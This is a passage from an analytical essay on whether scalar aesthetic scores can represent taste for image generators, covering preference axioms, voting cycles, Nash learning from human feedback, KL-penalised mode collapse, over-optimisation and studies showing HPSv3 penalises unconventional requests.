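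In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement* (2020), C. Thi Nguyen offers an objection that would apply even to a perfect score. People want their aesthetic judgements to be correct, yet they think less of someone who simply copies an expert's. Copying would be sensible if correctness were all that mattered. Nguyen's explanation is that appreciating art is like playing a game or solving a crossword. The solver tries to get the right answers, but the point is the solving. Relying on a perfect score would defeat that point, just as looking up the answers does.

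How much this matters depends on why someone is using the tool. The designer has a client and a deadline, so she mainly needs a finished poster. Someone making pictures for pleasure loses more if the tool does the choosing. But even the designer, who would have saved an hour if the tool had gone straight to the fourth poster, benefited from rejecting the first three, because doing so helped her work out what she wanted.

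Whether designers would judge worse after years of such savings is an empirical question. People have long treated taste as a skill acquired through practice and teaching. Celine Nguyen writes that in 1835, when French goods dominated the luxury market, a British parliamentary committee investigated how to improve the nation's taste. Its report led to publicly funded design schools and to museums such as the V&A. If the committee was right that training improves taste, then taste could plausibly decline without training.

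### New art that people disliked at first

The podcast's hosts support Helliwell with familiar stories from art history. The first audience for Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* reportedly rioted, and people were slow to admire Van Gogh. A metric fitted to approval in 1913 would have given a low rank to music as dissonant as Stravinsky's, and a generator tuned to that metric would have learned to avoid such music.

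Li (2026), in *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, compares preference tuning to the Paris Salon of the 1860s, the official exhibition whose jury rejected painters including Manet. Li claims that tuning inherently suppresses work that founds movements, but offers no evidence for this. A score also doesn't have to be trained on the taste of a jury. Van Gogh and Stravinsky both had early admirers, and a score conditioned on those admirers could have ranked their work highly. The argument is much stronger against a score shared by everyone. Present-day scores can fail even on art that people already admire. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) report in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* that HPSv3 gives low marks to paintings by Munch and Matisse.

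The argument also assumes that the later admirers were right. If taste simply changes, as fashion does, a rating from 1913 was accurate for 1913 and only needs updating. The rating was mistaken only if the first audience missed something in the music, and Hume would probably have said they did.

Defenders of scores can reply that most work people reject is bad, and that we remember the exceptions because they are rare. To test this reply, suppose a jury sees 1,000 paintings. It likes 100, of which later generations admire 10, and rejects 900, of which later generations admire 9.

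| Jury's verdict | Paintings | Later admired | Share later admired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Rejected | 900 | 9 | 1% |

A painting the jury liked is ten times as likely to last as one it rejected, so anyone buying a single painting should listen to the jury. But the jury rejected 9 of the 19 paintings that last, and a generator that made only what the jury liked would produce none of those 9. The reply therefore works well for a designer who needs a poster, but it is much less reassuring about the future of art if most pictures come from generators tuned this way.

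Developers can also retrain a score when taste changes, which can happen quickly. In April 1914, less than a year after the disturbance, a Paris audience cheered a concert performance of *The Rite of Spring*. A score retrained every year would soon have reflected the change. But Parisians changed their minds after hearing the piece. If tools hide low-scoring pictures, people can't get used to them, and the next round of votes contains no evidence about them. A developer could counter this by showing users some low-scoring pictures, though they would also see more bad ones.

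People still make plenty of art without these tools, so new styles can reach the public in other ways. Arielli fears those ways could narrow. Generated pictures increasingly enter later models' training data, and he cites research suggesting that generative AI can make individuals more creative while reducing the variety of what they produce as a group.

The tools may also change taste by making one kind of picture easy to make. Arielli describes a contest that disqualified a real photograph by Suzi Dougherty because the organiser found it too perfect and took it for AI. Writers now avoid "delve" for a similar reason. Once anyone can have a glossy picture in seconds, gloss stops being a sign of skill and can start to look like a fault. A score trained on last year's choices to reward gloss will then have helped make gloss less attractive. Retraining can correct the score, but only after people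 have tired of the pictures it helped to produce.

### What practitioners say

Ben Blumenrose, a designer and venture capitalist, expects this reaction. He told Fast Company that designers will start doing things that computers can't or won't do. His firm uses the phrase "AI would never" for choices so odd or counterintuitive that only a person would make them. The magazine points out that someone may then teach those choices to an AI too.

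Ben Huffman of Contra doubts that models can have taste because "they just don't have a pulse". This is close to the acquaintance principle, but he asserts it without arguing for it. He also has a financial stake in the question, since his business does best if developers keep paying for human taste and never capture it. Contra has more than 1.7 million creative professionals in its network, and he expects feedback work, which pays top people about $50 to $250 an hour, to become a huge job category.

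Other companies express similar doubts but train their models in similar ways. Diego Rodriguez of Krea compares his product to the sword, not the samurai, and says he doesn't want to encode a closed definition of taste. Sumithra Bhakthavatsalam, who leads AI research at the design-software company Figma, says discernment remains uniquely human, but her team tunes its models on work that Figma's designers picked as "good" or "great".

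## Whether aesthetic preferences fit on a single scale

A taste score can only work if the preferences behind it can be ranked. This is a modest condition for one designer judging a short list of posters. Suppose she can compare any two posters, and whenever she likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, she also likes A at least as much as C. A developer can then score each poster by counting how many posters on the list she likes no more than that one, and the scores will reproduce her ranking.

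Reinforcement learning needs more than a ranking because a generator produces posters partly at random and training raises their average score, which depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order. The designer also sees posters one after another, and her view of one may depend on those before it. Decision theorists have established exactly which preferences a scalar can represent under these conditions, but much less is known about whether people's preferences between pictures are among them.

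### The reward hypothesis and its axioms

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that any goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a scalar signal received over time. His hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express, whereas Silver and colleagues' claim was about what maximising a reward can produce.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when the hypothesis is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are finite sequences of events, and between gambles over histories. For the designer, a history could be a whole session with the tool. Below, A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B, and A ~ B means that they are equally good. The expression pA + (1 − p)C is a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. There are five axioms:

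- Completeness: A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The designer must have a verdict on any two sessions, even if it is that they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Her preferences can't run in a circle.
- Independence: A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any p strictly between 0 and 1. If she prefers poster A to poster B, she must also prefer a tool that returns A or C on a coin toss to one that returns B or C.
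- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p. Suppose A is a brilliant poster, B is adequate and C is plagiarised. She must then accept some small risk of C for the chance of getting A.
- Temporal γ-indifference: for any event t there is a number γ, from 0 to 1, such that (t·A)/(1 + γ) + γB/(1 + γ) ~ (t·B)/(1 + γ) + γA/(1 + γ), where t·A means t followed by A, and the fractions are probabilities. In plain words, putting the same event before A and before B multiplies the gap in value between them by γ.

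The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that preferences satisfy all four exactly when some function u assigns higher values to preferred outcomes and assigns each gamble the average of its outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities. The reward for a new event t after a history h can then be u(h·t) − u(h), the value that t adds. This is a conditioned score, because it may depend on everything earlier in the session.

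Bowling and colleagues prove that adding the fifth axiom gives a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest event:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This last axiom is the hardest to accept for art. Suppose the designer normally prefers glossy pictures to rough ones, but after seeing a glossy one she would rather see a rough one next. The first picture has reversed her preference, and no γ between 0 and 1 can reverse the sign of a gap. Contrast and repetition often have this effect in both music and pictures. But her preferences could still satisfy the other four axioms, so this is a reason to condition the score on the session rather than give up on scalars.

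Independence can also fail, as Bowling and colleagues show with goals that set a limit on an average. Their argument carries over to design. Suppose a studio wants the most striking generator whose posters are readable at least half the time. Generator A scores 4 for strikingness, and half its posters are readable. Generator B scores 9, but none of its posters are readable, so the studio prefers A. If each is mixed equally with generator C, which scores 5 and is always readable, the mixture of A and C scores 4.5, while the mixture of B and C scores 7 and is still readable half the time. The studio now prefers the mixture containing B, which violates independence. Adding readability to the strikingness score with a fixed weight would restore independence, but it would also change the studio's goal.

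The theorem shows that a Markov reward can match someone's preferences exactly if and only if those preferences satisfy all the axioms. It doesn't show whether designers' preferences satisfy them, or whether a developer could learn the reward from a few hundred clicks.

Psychologists have documented many ways people depart from the von Neumann–Morgenstern account. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so a person who chooses inconsistently may still have a goal she could state consistently. This is a fair defence of the hypothesis, but it helps a developer less, because a reward model can learn about the goal only from the choices.

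### Goals that depend on several parts at once

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that no Markov reward can express certain simple tasks. In one, an agent on a grid can choose any direction but must always move in that direction. In another, an agent must choose a different action in each of two states.

The second task resembles a common design brief. Suppose a leaflet can have a red or blue front and a red or blue back, and the client will accept any leaflet whose sides differ. A tool scores each side separately, with f for the front and b for the back, and adds the two. The acceptable leaflets score

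f(red) + b(blue) and f(blue) + b(red)

The unacceptable ones score

f(red) + b(red) and f(blue) + b(blue)

Each line contains the same four numbers, so the two sums are equal. The developer therefore can't choose numbers that make both acceptable leaflets score higher than both unacceptable ones.

In small simulated environments, Abel and colleagues found that such tasks were not rare, and that they became more common as the acceptable behaviours differed more from one another. But the study considered only rewards that ignore history. A score based on the whole leaflet can give 1 to leaflets with different sides and 0 to the rest. The result is a good argument against judging the parts of a work separately, but it doesn't settle whether one number can represent a judgement of the whole.

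### Mozart and Michelangelo

Completeness is harder to defend by giving the score more information. The philosopher Ruth Chang asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Many people would say that neither was. Chang uses a small improvement to test whether this means they were equally creative. She supposes a Mozart slightly more creative than the real one. If the real Mozart and Michelangelo were equally creative, the improved Mozart would be more creative than Michelangelo. Yet the improvement doesn't seem to settle the comparison, so the two were not equally creative.

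Chang thinks Mozart and Michelangelo can be compared, but that they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She argues that Mozart is clearly more creative than a talentless painter, and that one could improve the painter in tiny steps until he was as good as Michelangelo. It would be odd if one of those steps made the comparison impossible. Completeness fails whether the two artists are on a par or incomparable, and a scalar can't represent either relation because one number is always greater than, less than or equal to another.

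A designer could easily find herself unable to rank a spare typographic poster against a crowded illustrated one, and still be unable to rank them after sharpening the lettering on the first.

One reply is that she is merely uncertain. Suppose she thinks the typographic poster might be anything from 3 points better than the illustrated one to 3 points worse. If sharper lettering adds half a point to the typographic poster, she can be sure that the new version is better than the old one and still doubt that it is better than the illustrated poster. On this account, there is a complete ranking, but she doesn't know what it is.

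Chang answers with the case of someone sipping coffee and tea to decide which tastes better to her. Uncertainty seems out of place here, because she has both cups in front of her and is the best authority on her own enjoyment. Yet she may still find that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea doesn't taste better than the coffee either. This is persuasive about liking, but less so about a judgement of taste in Kant's sense, because someone who can be wrong about a poster's merit can also be unsure of it.

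Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object to researchers assuming completeness without noticing. They cite Chang's point that things are comparable only in some respect, so a stick can be greater than a billiard ball in length or mass but not simply greater. A design brief partly settles which respect matters, since the designer is comparing festival posters as festival posters. But Mozart and Michelangelo are hard to rank even on creativity alone. Abel and colleagues don't propose abandoning rewards, but they ask researchers to be aware of what a reward rules out and to stay open to other ways of describing goals.

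In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that utility functions leave out the possibility that human values have no common measure, and that a rational agent need not obey expected utility theory. If they are right, a designer can decline to rank two posters without making a mistake that a better score should correct.

If neither of two posters is better and a tool only has to show one, the designer loses little when the tool chooses by an arbitrary score difference of 0.01. The same difference does more harm in training, where it can make a generator produce one kind of poster and rarely the other.

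### Three viewers and three posters

Transitivity can fail for a group even when every member has a perfectly good ranking. Suppose three people rank three posters:

| Viewer | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cleo | C | A | B |

Ana and Cleo prefer poster A to poster B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cleo prefer C to A. Each poster therefore beats one of the others by two votes to one, so the group's preferences form a cycle, which is known as the Condorcet paradox.

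The Bradley–Terry model can't represent a circle of preferences. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that the model's best-fitting scores reproduce each output's average win rate against the outputs in the data. Suppose poster A wins 67% of its votes against B, B wins 67% against C, and C wins 67% against A, so each poster averages 50%. If people compare every pair equally often, the model gives all three posters the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, instead of the actual 67% to 33%.

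Replacing the Bradley–Terry formula wouldn't help when majority preferences form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Any score that ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C, which contradicts the majority's preference for C over A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when no pair is tied, a score can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle.

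The fitted scores also depend on which posters people happened to compare. Suppose people compare A with B twice as often as they compare either with C. The best fit now puts A about 0.27 above B, with C halfway between them. People's preferences haven't changed, but a tool that maximises this score will always choose A, which loses to C by two votes to one. Munos and colleagues prove that the scores depend in some way on sampling whenever the Bradley–Terry model can't fit the preferences exactly.

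It is less clear how often this happens. If three people each pick one of the six possible rankings of three outputs at random, 12 of the 216 combinations (about 5.6%) form a circle. Liu and colleagues get about 6% by simulating large groups in which every division of people among the six rankings is equally likely. They also prove that as a panel of fixed size ranks more outputs, the probability of at least one circle approaches 100%.

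This last result may be less damaging than it sounds, because it assumes that people draw their rankings at random from a Luce model, in which each output i has a weight λᵢ and people tend to rank outputs with larger weights higher. A random person then prefers output i to output j with probability λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with log λᵢ as the score. The population therefore has an exact shared score, and the circles come from asking a small panel about a great many outputs. If the weights are unequal, asking more people about the same outputs would gradually remove the circles. The theorem doesn't show that real audiences contain lasting circles like Ana, Ben and Cleo's, though they may well.

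### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues propose training a generator without scoring its outputs. They first train a preference model to estimate P(y ≻ y′ | x), the probability that a random person prefers output y to output y′ for the prompt x. This model can learn that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, since it makes a separate prediction for each pair.

They then look for a generator that no rival can beat:

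π* = arg max over π of ( min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) )

Here π is the generator being trained and π′ is any competing generator. For each candidate π, the inner part finds the competing generator that does best against it, and the outer part picks the candidate that does best against its strongest competitor. When both sides use such a generator, neither can do better by switching to another, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

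For the three posters, the solution is to show each one a third of the time. Against a rival that always shows A, the tool then wins 50% of the time when it shows A, 33% when it shows B and 67% when it shows C, which averages to 50%. The same holds against B and C, so no rival can win more than half the time. With any other mixture, some rival can. A rival that always shows C would win 67% of the time against a tool that always shows A, and about 54% against one that shows A half the time and the others a quarter each.

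Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for each side, which gives the game exactly one equilibrium. In their training method, Nash-MD, the current generator competes against a blend of itself and the model it started from. They prove that, in a simplified setting, the current generator approaches the equilibrium. Many older methods guarantee this only for an average over all earlier versions, and storing those versions would take a lot of memory for a large network.

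Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summaries of online posts, not pictures. A language model, PaLM 2 Large, chose the summaries from the best Nash-MD version over those from a version trained with an ordinary reward model 59.8% of the time. But the two versions learned from different kinds of model, and they say the test was not meant to show which method is better.

The method is less convenient than scoring. To rank 100 posters, a reward model has to produce 100 scores, while a preference model has to consider 4,950 pairs. Krea chose a scalar partly for this reason. The pairwise results also may not yield a ranking, so the tool can't always pick a best poster.

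In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reduce the computation needed by giving each output a list of numbers instead of one. The network processes each output only once, as a reward model does. In the simplest version, two numbers place each output on a plane, and the predicted preference between two outputs depends on their distances from the centre and the angle between them. Three posters spaced evenly around a circle can then each be preferred to the next.

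This method correctly predicted 100% of the comparisons in text data that the team had arranged into circles, while Bradley–Terry predicted 50% to 62.9%. On RewardBench, an ordinary test of text preferences, the gain was 7.4 points with a small network but only 1.3 with a larger one that already scored 90.6%. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that circles explain few of a good reward model's errors on that test.

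Nash learning also protects variety only in some cases. Liu and colleagues show that, without a KL penalty or ties, it produces a mixture of outputs exactly when no single output beats all the others. In one of their examples, an output beats its three rivals with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote. The Nash solution is to show that output every time, even though nearly half the audience prefers the rival in each comparison.

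Even with the equal mixture, Ana, Ben and Cleo each get their favourite poster only a third of the time, because the preference model predicts a random person's choice without using the viewer's identity. A separate score for each person would give all three their favourite every time. Nash learning is more useful when the viewer's identity is unknown, or when everyone has to see the same work, though in the second case it amounts to drawing lots.

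### Circles in one person's choices

A personal score fails if one person's own preferences run in a circle. That can happen without any carelessness. Suppose the designer rates three posters like this:

| Poster | Legibility | Beauty |
|---|---|---|
| D | 8 | 5 |
| E | 7 | 6 |
| F | 6 | 7 |

Suppose a person choosing a street poster ignores a one-point difference in legibility, since nobody in the street would notice it, and picks the more beautiful poster. When the difference is two points or more, she picks the more legible one. Poster D is one point more legible than E, and E is one point more legible than F, but F is the most beautiful and D the least. She therefore prefers E to D and F to E, but D to F. Her rule is sensible for each pair, but no score can reproduce her choices, because F would have to score higher than E, E higher than D, and D higher than F.

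The psychologist Amos Tversky described rules of this kind in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), and his examples included choices between gambles. Munos and colleagues cite his work and note that researchers have long debated whether individuals really have intransitive preferences. Gambles are also a rather special case because they give the chooser numbers to compare. Someone looking at two posters may see each as a whole and never apply a rule about legibility.

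The image datasets can't show whether aesthetic preferences fit on a single scale, because the ways researchers collected them mostly rule out circular preferences. Xu and colleagues' raters ranked several images, and a ranking can't contain a circle. PAMELA's raters moved a slider, which records a scalar whatever the rater was thinking. Kirstain and colleagues' web app dropped each rejected image, so a user who chose E over D and then F over E would never see D beside F, a comparison that could have completed a circle.

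Ma and colleagues' raters did compare pairs, and their votes could in principle reveal circular preferences within a group. But the team trained only on pairs with a confident verdict, which would tend to exclude two-to-one splits like Ana, Ben and Cleo's. High accuracy on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that taste is transitive.

A circle in a single set of answers can also be noise. Someone who picks at random will form a circle in a quarter of groups of three posters, on average. Even someone whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly will form one about 13% of the time when the posters' scores are 2, 1 and 0. Researchers therefore have to ask the same person about the same pairs repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues cite economists' work on people who don't always make the same choice when asked again, but repeated judgements of one tool's posters would be better evidence.

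### An experiment to tell the failures apart

A shared score, a personal score and the Bradley–Terry formula can each fail while other scalar methods still work. Repeated comparisons would show which of them was at fault:

| Result | What fails | What could still work |
|---|---|---|
| Each person has a steady ranking, but the group's votes form a circle | Any shared score | A score for each person |
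| One person's usual choices form a circle | Any single set of scores for that person | A model that compares pairs |
| The choices form a ranking, but the percentages don't add up | The Bradley–Terry formula | A scalar score with a different formula |
| A person can't rank two posters, and a small improvement doesn't help | Possibly completeness | Showing both posters |

Preference percentages could easily violate the Bradley–Terry formula without changing the ranking. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. The formula then requires A to beat C 88% of the time. If A beats C only 75% of the time, the formula is wrong, but the ranking is still A, B, C.

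Researchers could test for all four results with six posters made by one generator from one prompt. Six posters make 15 pairs. Each person would judge every pair ten times, with other pairs in between and the posters swapping sides, for a total of 150 choices, or about 25 minutes at ten seconds each. Spreading the choices over a few days would make it harder to remember earlier answers, though people's taste could change over much longer gaps. Ten repeats would reveal a strong circle, where someone chose the same way eight or nine times out of ten on each pair, but could easily miss a faint one.

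To test for incomparability, a researcher could take two posters that a person chooses about equally often and slightly improve one of them. Suppose the person then prefers the improved version to the original 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the two original posters have equal scores, so the improved version should also beat the other poster 73% of the time. If it won only 52% of the time, the formula would be wrong.

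That still wouldn't prove that the posters were incomparable. Two versions of the same poster are easier to compare than two different posters, so she might be unsure how the different ones rank. The researchers could let her study them for longer and ask again. If she then settled on one and kept to it, she had probably been uncertain. If she still had no preference after a week with both posters on her wall, incomparability would be a more plausible explanation.

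## What happens when a model is trained to maximise an aesthetic score

Even if a score matched people's preferences exactly in the six-poster test, tuning a generator to raise that score would change how often it makes each kind of picture, as well as the pictures' average quality. A kind of picture that viewers only slightly prefer could come to make up nearly all of the output. If the score contains errors, tuning also tends to move the generator towards the pictures that the score overrates most.

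### How a 55-to-45 preference becomes 98 to 2

A developer who uses a KL penalty looks for the generator π that maximises

(average of r(x, y) over outputs y from π) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the generator before tuning and

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

The sum runs over all possible outputs. It is zero when the two generators behave identically and grows as they diverge. The constant β sets how heavily the developer penalises divergence.

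At the best π, moving a little probability from one output to another can't improve the total. This means that r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) must be the same for every output. Rearranging gives the solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in full:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Tuning multiplies each output's original probability by exp(score/β), and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

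Suppose a generator makes glossy and rough posters equally often, and people prefer a glossy poster to a rough one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, glossy posters score about 0.20 higher (log(0.55/0.45)). If β is 0.05, tuning makes a glossy poster about 55 times as likely as a rough one (exp(0.20/0.05)), so the tuned generator makes glossy posters about 98% of the time.

| β | Share of glossy posters after tuning |
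|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

The score correctly predicts that 55% of people will choose the glossy poster. When β is 1, the generator produces the glossy poster 55% of the time, and smaller values of β increase that share.

Tuning the generator benefits people very little. If viewers compared its posters with the original generator's, they would prefer the tuned generator's only 52.4% of the time. But the chance that a designer who asks for four posters gets four glossy ones rises from 6% to 93%.

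The harm is greatest if the 45% are always the same users, because they now see the rough posters they like only 2% of the time. A personal score would give them those posters, but each user would then see almost nothing else.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that better data, more computing power or perfect optimisation would not prevent a generator's output from narrowing, because a narrow generator is often the correct solution to the problem developers set. In their example, the regularisation strength β is 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, and a score difference of 0.1 makes the better output more than 10⁴³ times as likely as a rival that was originally equally common. This effect depends on the ratio of the score difference to β, so a value of β means little without knowing how the developers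 scaled their scores.

The penalty doesn't always favour the most common style. If rough posters start at 5% of the output and β is 0.05, a score advantage of only 0.15, equivalent to about 54% of people preferring them, makes them as common as glossy ones. If 60% prefer them, they take over 99% of the output. But if both styles have the same score, the solution keeps them at 5% and 95% for any β.

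### Loss of variety in image models

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much variety image generators lose when developers tune them with GRPO to raise PickScore. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Visual difference measures how different the pictures for a prompt look from one another. The Vendi score is roughly the number of distinct pictures in a set, and coverage is roughly the share of the original generator's range that remains after tuning.

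| Version | PickScore, rescaled to 0–1 | Visual difference | Vendi score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.17 | 0.65 | 72.7 | 1.00 |
| Tuned, no KL penalty | 0.74 | 0.38 | 36.2 | 0.07 |
| Tuned, KL penalty | 0.74 | 0.40 | 39.1 | 0.08 |

Tuning halved the number of distinct pictures, and the KL penalty recovered very little of the lost variety. A stronger penalty would have preserved more, but the aesthetic score would have risen less.

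Training can also make the loss worse than the formula predicts, because it applies the penalty only to pictures that the generator currently makes. Once the generator has almost stopped making rough posters, they rarely appear in training, so the penalty does little to bring them back.

Even a yes/no score can narrow the output. In theory, tuning on such a score leaves the proportions among acceptable outputs unchanged, but *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a network may be unable to represent this ideal solution exactly. When β is small, a generator that makes a few safe outputs can then beat one that makes varied outputs and occasionally fails. This is the paper's qualitative prediction, so a developer can't use it to estimate how much variety to expect.

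### Over-optimisation

A generator can lose variety while people like each of its pictures at least as much as before. In over-optimisation, people like the pictures less, because the generator learns to make pictures that the score overrates.

Suppose one poster in 1,000 has a harsh artificial glow. The reward model gives it a score of 1 and gives every other poster 0. People dislike the glow, so its correct score would be −1. A test with 500 pairs of posters would contain about one glowing poster, so the reward model would look almost perfect. The solution to the KL-penalised objective gives these results:

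| β | Share of posters with the glow after tuning |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

At β = 0.1, the average score has risen from almost 0 to 0.96, but people would prefer the original generator's posters about 72% of the time. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary pictures is therefore weak evidence of whether a developer can safely maximise its score.

Image generators show similar problems. The unrequested person Kao and colleagues saw beside the chef's hat and snowball appeared after 500 steps of tuning on HPSv3. They report that standard image scores often overvalue bright light, high contrast, sharp detail and compositions centred on people. In the PAMELA study, people liked pictures optimised for HPSv3 or Q-Align less than unoptimised pictures.

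Developers can raise β or stop training earlier, but both also limit the improvements they want. Some add separate scores or a rubric, and others apply the KL penalty selectively. In a comparison by Liu, Li and colleagues, one selective method, GARDO, achieved a higher PickScore and more variety than a uniform KL penalty. But PickScore was also the training target, so the higher score doesn't show that people liked the pictures more. To find that out, developers need people to compare pictures from the tuned and original generators. They also need to show people whole sets of pictures, because comparing one picture at a time would mostly miss a loss of variety.

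### Requests for unconventional pictures

Guo and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tested whether a user who finds the default style too polished can get a different one by asking for it. They took 300 captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. A language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, rewrote each caption to request qualities that people usually rate poorly, such as poor lighting, missing detail or a negative mood. Each generator then made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt.

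Guo and colleagues gave several scorers both pictures and the rewritten prompt. The table, which leaves out ties, shows how often each scorer gave the higher score to the picture that fitted the prompt better, according to Qwen. BLIP, like CLIP, is a network that matches pictures to text.

| Scorer | Tuned on people's preferences | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | No | 0.97 |
| CLIP | No | 0.91 |
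| PickScore | Yes | 0.85 |
| ImageReward | Yes | 0.76 |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 0.57 |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 0.38 |

HPSv3 gave the higher score to the conventional picture, which the user had not asked for, more than half the time. The same thing happened with facial expressions. Guo and colleagues made pictures of happy people and edited them to look angry, afraid or sad, trying to keep everything else the same. When the prompt specified anger, HPSv3 scored the angry picture above the happy one only 19% of the time, while BLIP did so 96% of the time.

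The team also measured how far each generator moved from its usual style when asked to. They used HPSv3 to score the usual-style picture and the unconventional one against the original caption, and recorded how much lower the unconventional one scored. A larger drop means a bigger departure from conventional prettiness.

| Generator | Tuning | Drop in HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | Probably some aesthetic tuning | 3.2 |
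| DanceFlux | Flux Dev tuned further on HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 1.1 |
| Flux Krea | The Krea team's own taste | 4.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | No added tuning | 5.2 |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | PickScore | 2.8 |
| Nano Banana | Undisclosed | 9.4 |

DanceFlux's results hardly changed between its ordinary and unconventional pictures. In about 64% of cases, Qwen rated the unconventional picture as fitting the request no better than the ordinary one. Results from the version of Stable Diffusion tuned on PickScore also changed less than those from the untuned version, but it satisfied the requests about as often, with no statistically significant difference. The tuned version may have produced prettier pictures that still did what the user asked.

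The revised study adds a test on 2,928 photographs with effects such as deliberate blur and film grain. For each one, a generator made a clean picture of the same subject. Given a prompt that asked for the effect, HPSv3 still scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale from about 0 to 15.

Guo and colleagues also scored about 10,000 paintings. The paintings averaged 5.86, which would have ranked tenth of twelve on a leaderboard of image generators in August 2025. Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while conventionally attractive AI images often score between 10 and 15.

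### Whether the fault lies in the scalar

Guo and colleagues conclude that tuning on a universal aesthetic preference suppresses legitimate artistic expression. They also describe reducing aesthetics to a single reward score as value capture. Their results support the first claim much better than the second. CLIP, BLIP and PickScore each give a picture a single score, and all three usually scored the picture that fitted the unusual prompt higher, so a scalar score can reflect such requests.

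The difference may come from the scorers' training data. The people whose choices trained PickScore had mostly written the prompts themselves, so they had a reason to care whether the images matched them. HPSv3's raters had not written the prompts, and discarding the pairs they disagreed on probably removed many unconventional pictures. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the scorers' different networks could also contribute to the difference. A developer could test the explanation by training the same network on each kind of data.

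Adding a score for prompt following doesn't necessarily solve the problem. DanceFlux's training included CLIP, which did well as a scorer, yet DanceFlux followed the unusual prompts badly. One possible reason is that HPSv2.1 had more influence on the combined reward. The CLIP and BLIP results are also more informative about prompt matching than about taste. They suggest that a scalar can detect that a poster is rough, as the designer requested, but they aren't evidence that it can pick the best of four rough posters.

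Nano Banana shows that one generator can make polished pictures by default and unpolished ones on request, but it is a closed Google model, so outsiders can't tell whether its training used a scalar score. Flux Krea followed the unusual prompts best among the Flux models, but it started from a rawer version of Flux, so its advantage may not come from the Krea team's taste.

The accuracy figures rely on Qwen's judgement of which picture fitted better, and Qwen also wrote the prompts. People checked its verdicts, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.80 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement). Mistakes by Qwen are unlikely to explain HPSv3's result. For HPSv3's true accuracy to reach 50%, about 12% of the verdicts would have to be wrong, all in the direction that hurt HPSv3. Small differences between scorers are less trustworthy. The study's other statistics suggest that the unconventional picture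 was the right answer in at least about nine in ten pairs. The test should also include prompts for which the conventional picture is right, because a scorer that always favoured unconventional pictures would have done very well on this one.

The result for paintings is the weakest. HPSv3 was trained mainly on generated images and photographs, so it may be unreliable on paintings (a domain gap). Guo and colleagues tried to rule this out by showing that BLIP could match the paintings to their captions almost perfectly. But BLIP is a different network, and recognising what a painting shows is easier than judging it. The leaderboard scores also came from different prompts, and Bradley–Terry training doesn't make scores comparable between prompts. The photograph test avoids this last problem by comparing two pictures under one prompt. It would be stronger with ordinary sharp photographs as a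 control, to check whether HPSv3 simply gives generated pictures higher scores.

### Why chatbots repeat the same answers

Language models lose variety too, and their human raters may be partly responsible. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters favour familiar phrasing even when it is no better. They model the learned score as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π₀(y | x) + noise

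where r_true is the text's real merit and α measures the raters' bias towards text that the original model finds likely. Putting this score into the solution above, with the noise left out, gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^γ exp( r_true(x, y) / β ), where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose two coffee jokes are equally good, and the original model tells the familiar one 60% of the time. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, then γ is 6, and the tuned model tells the familiar joke 92% of the time. People's real preferences are evenly balanced here, unlike in the poster example, so the increase comes from the raters' bias towards the familiar joke.

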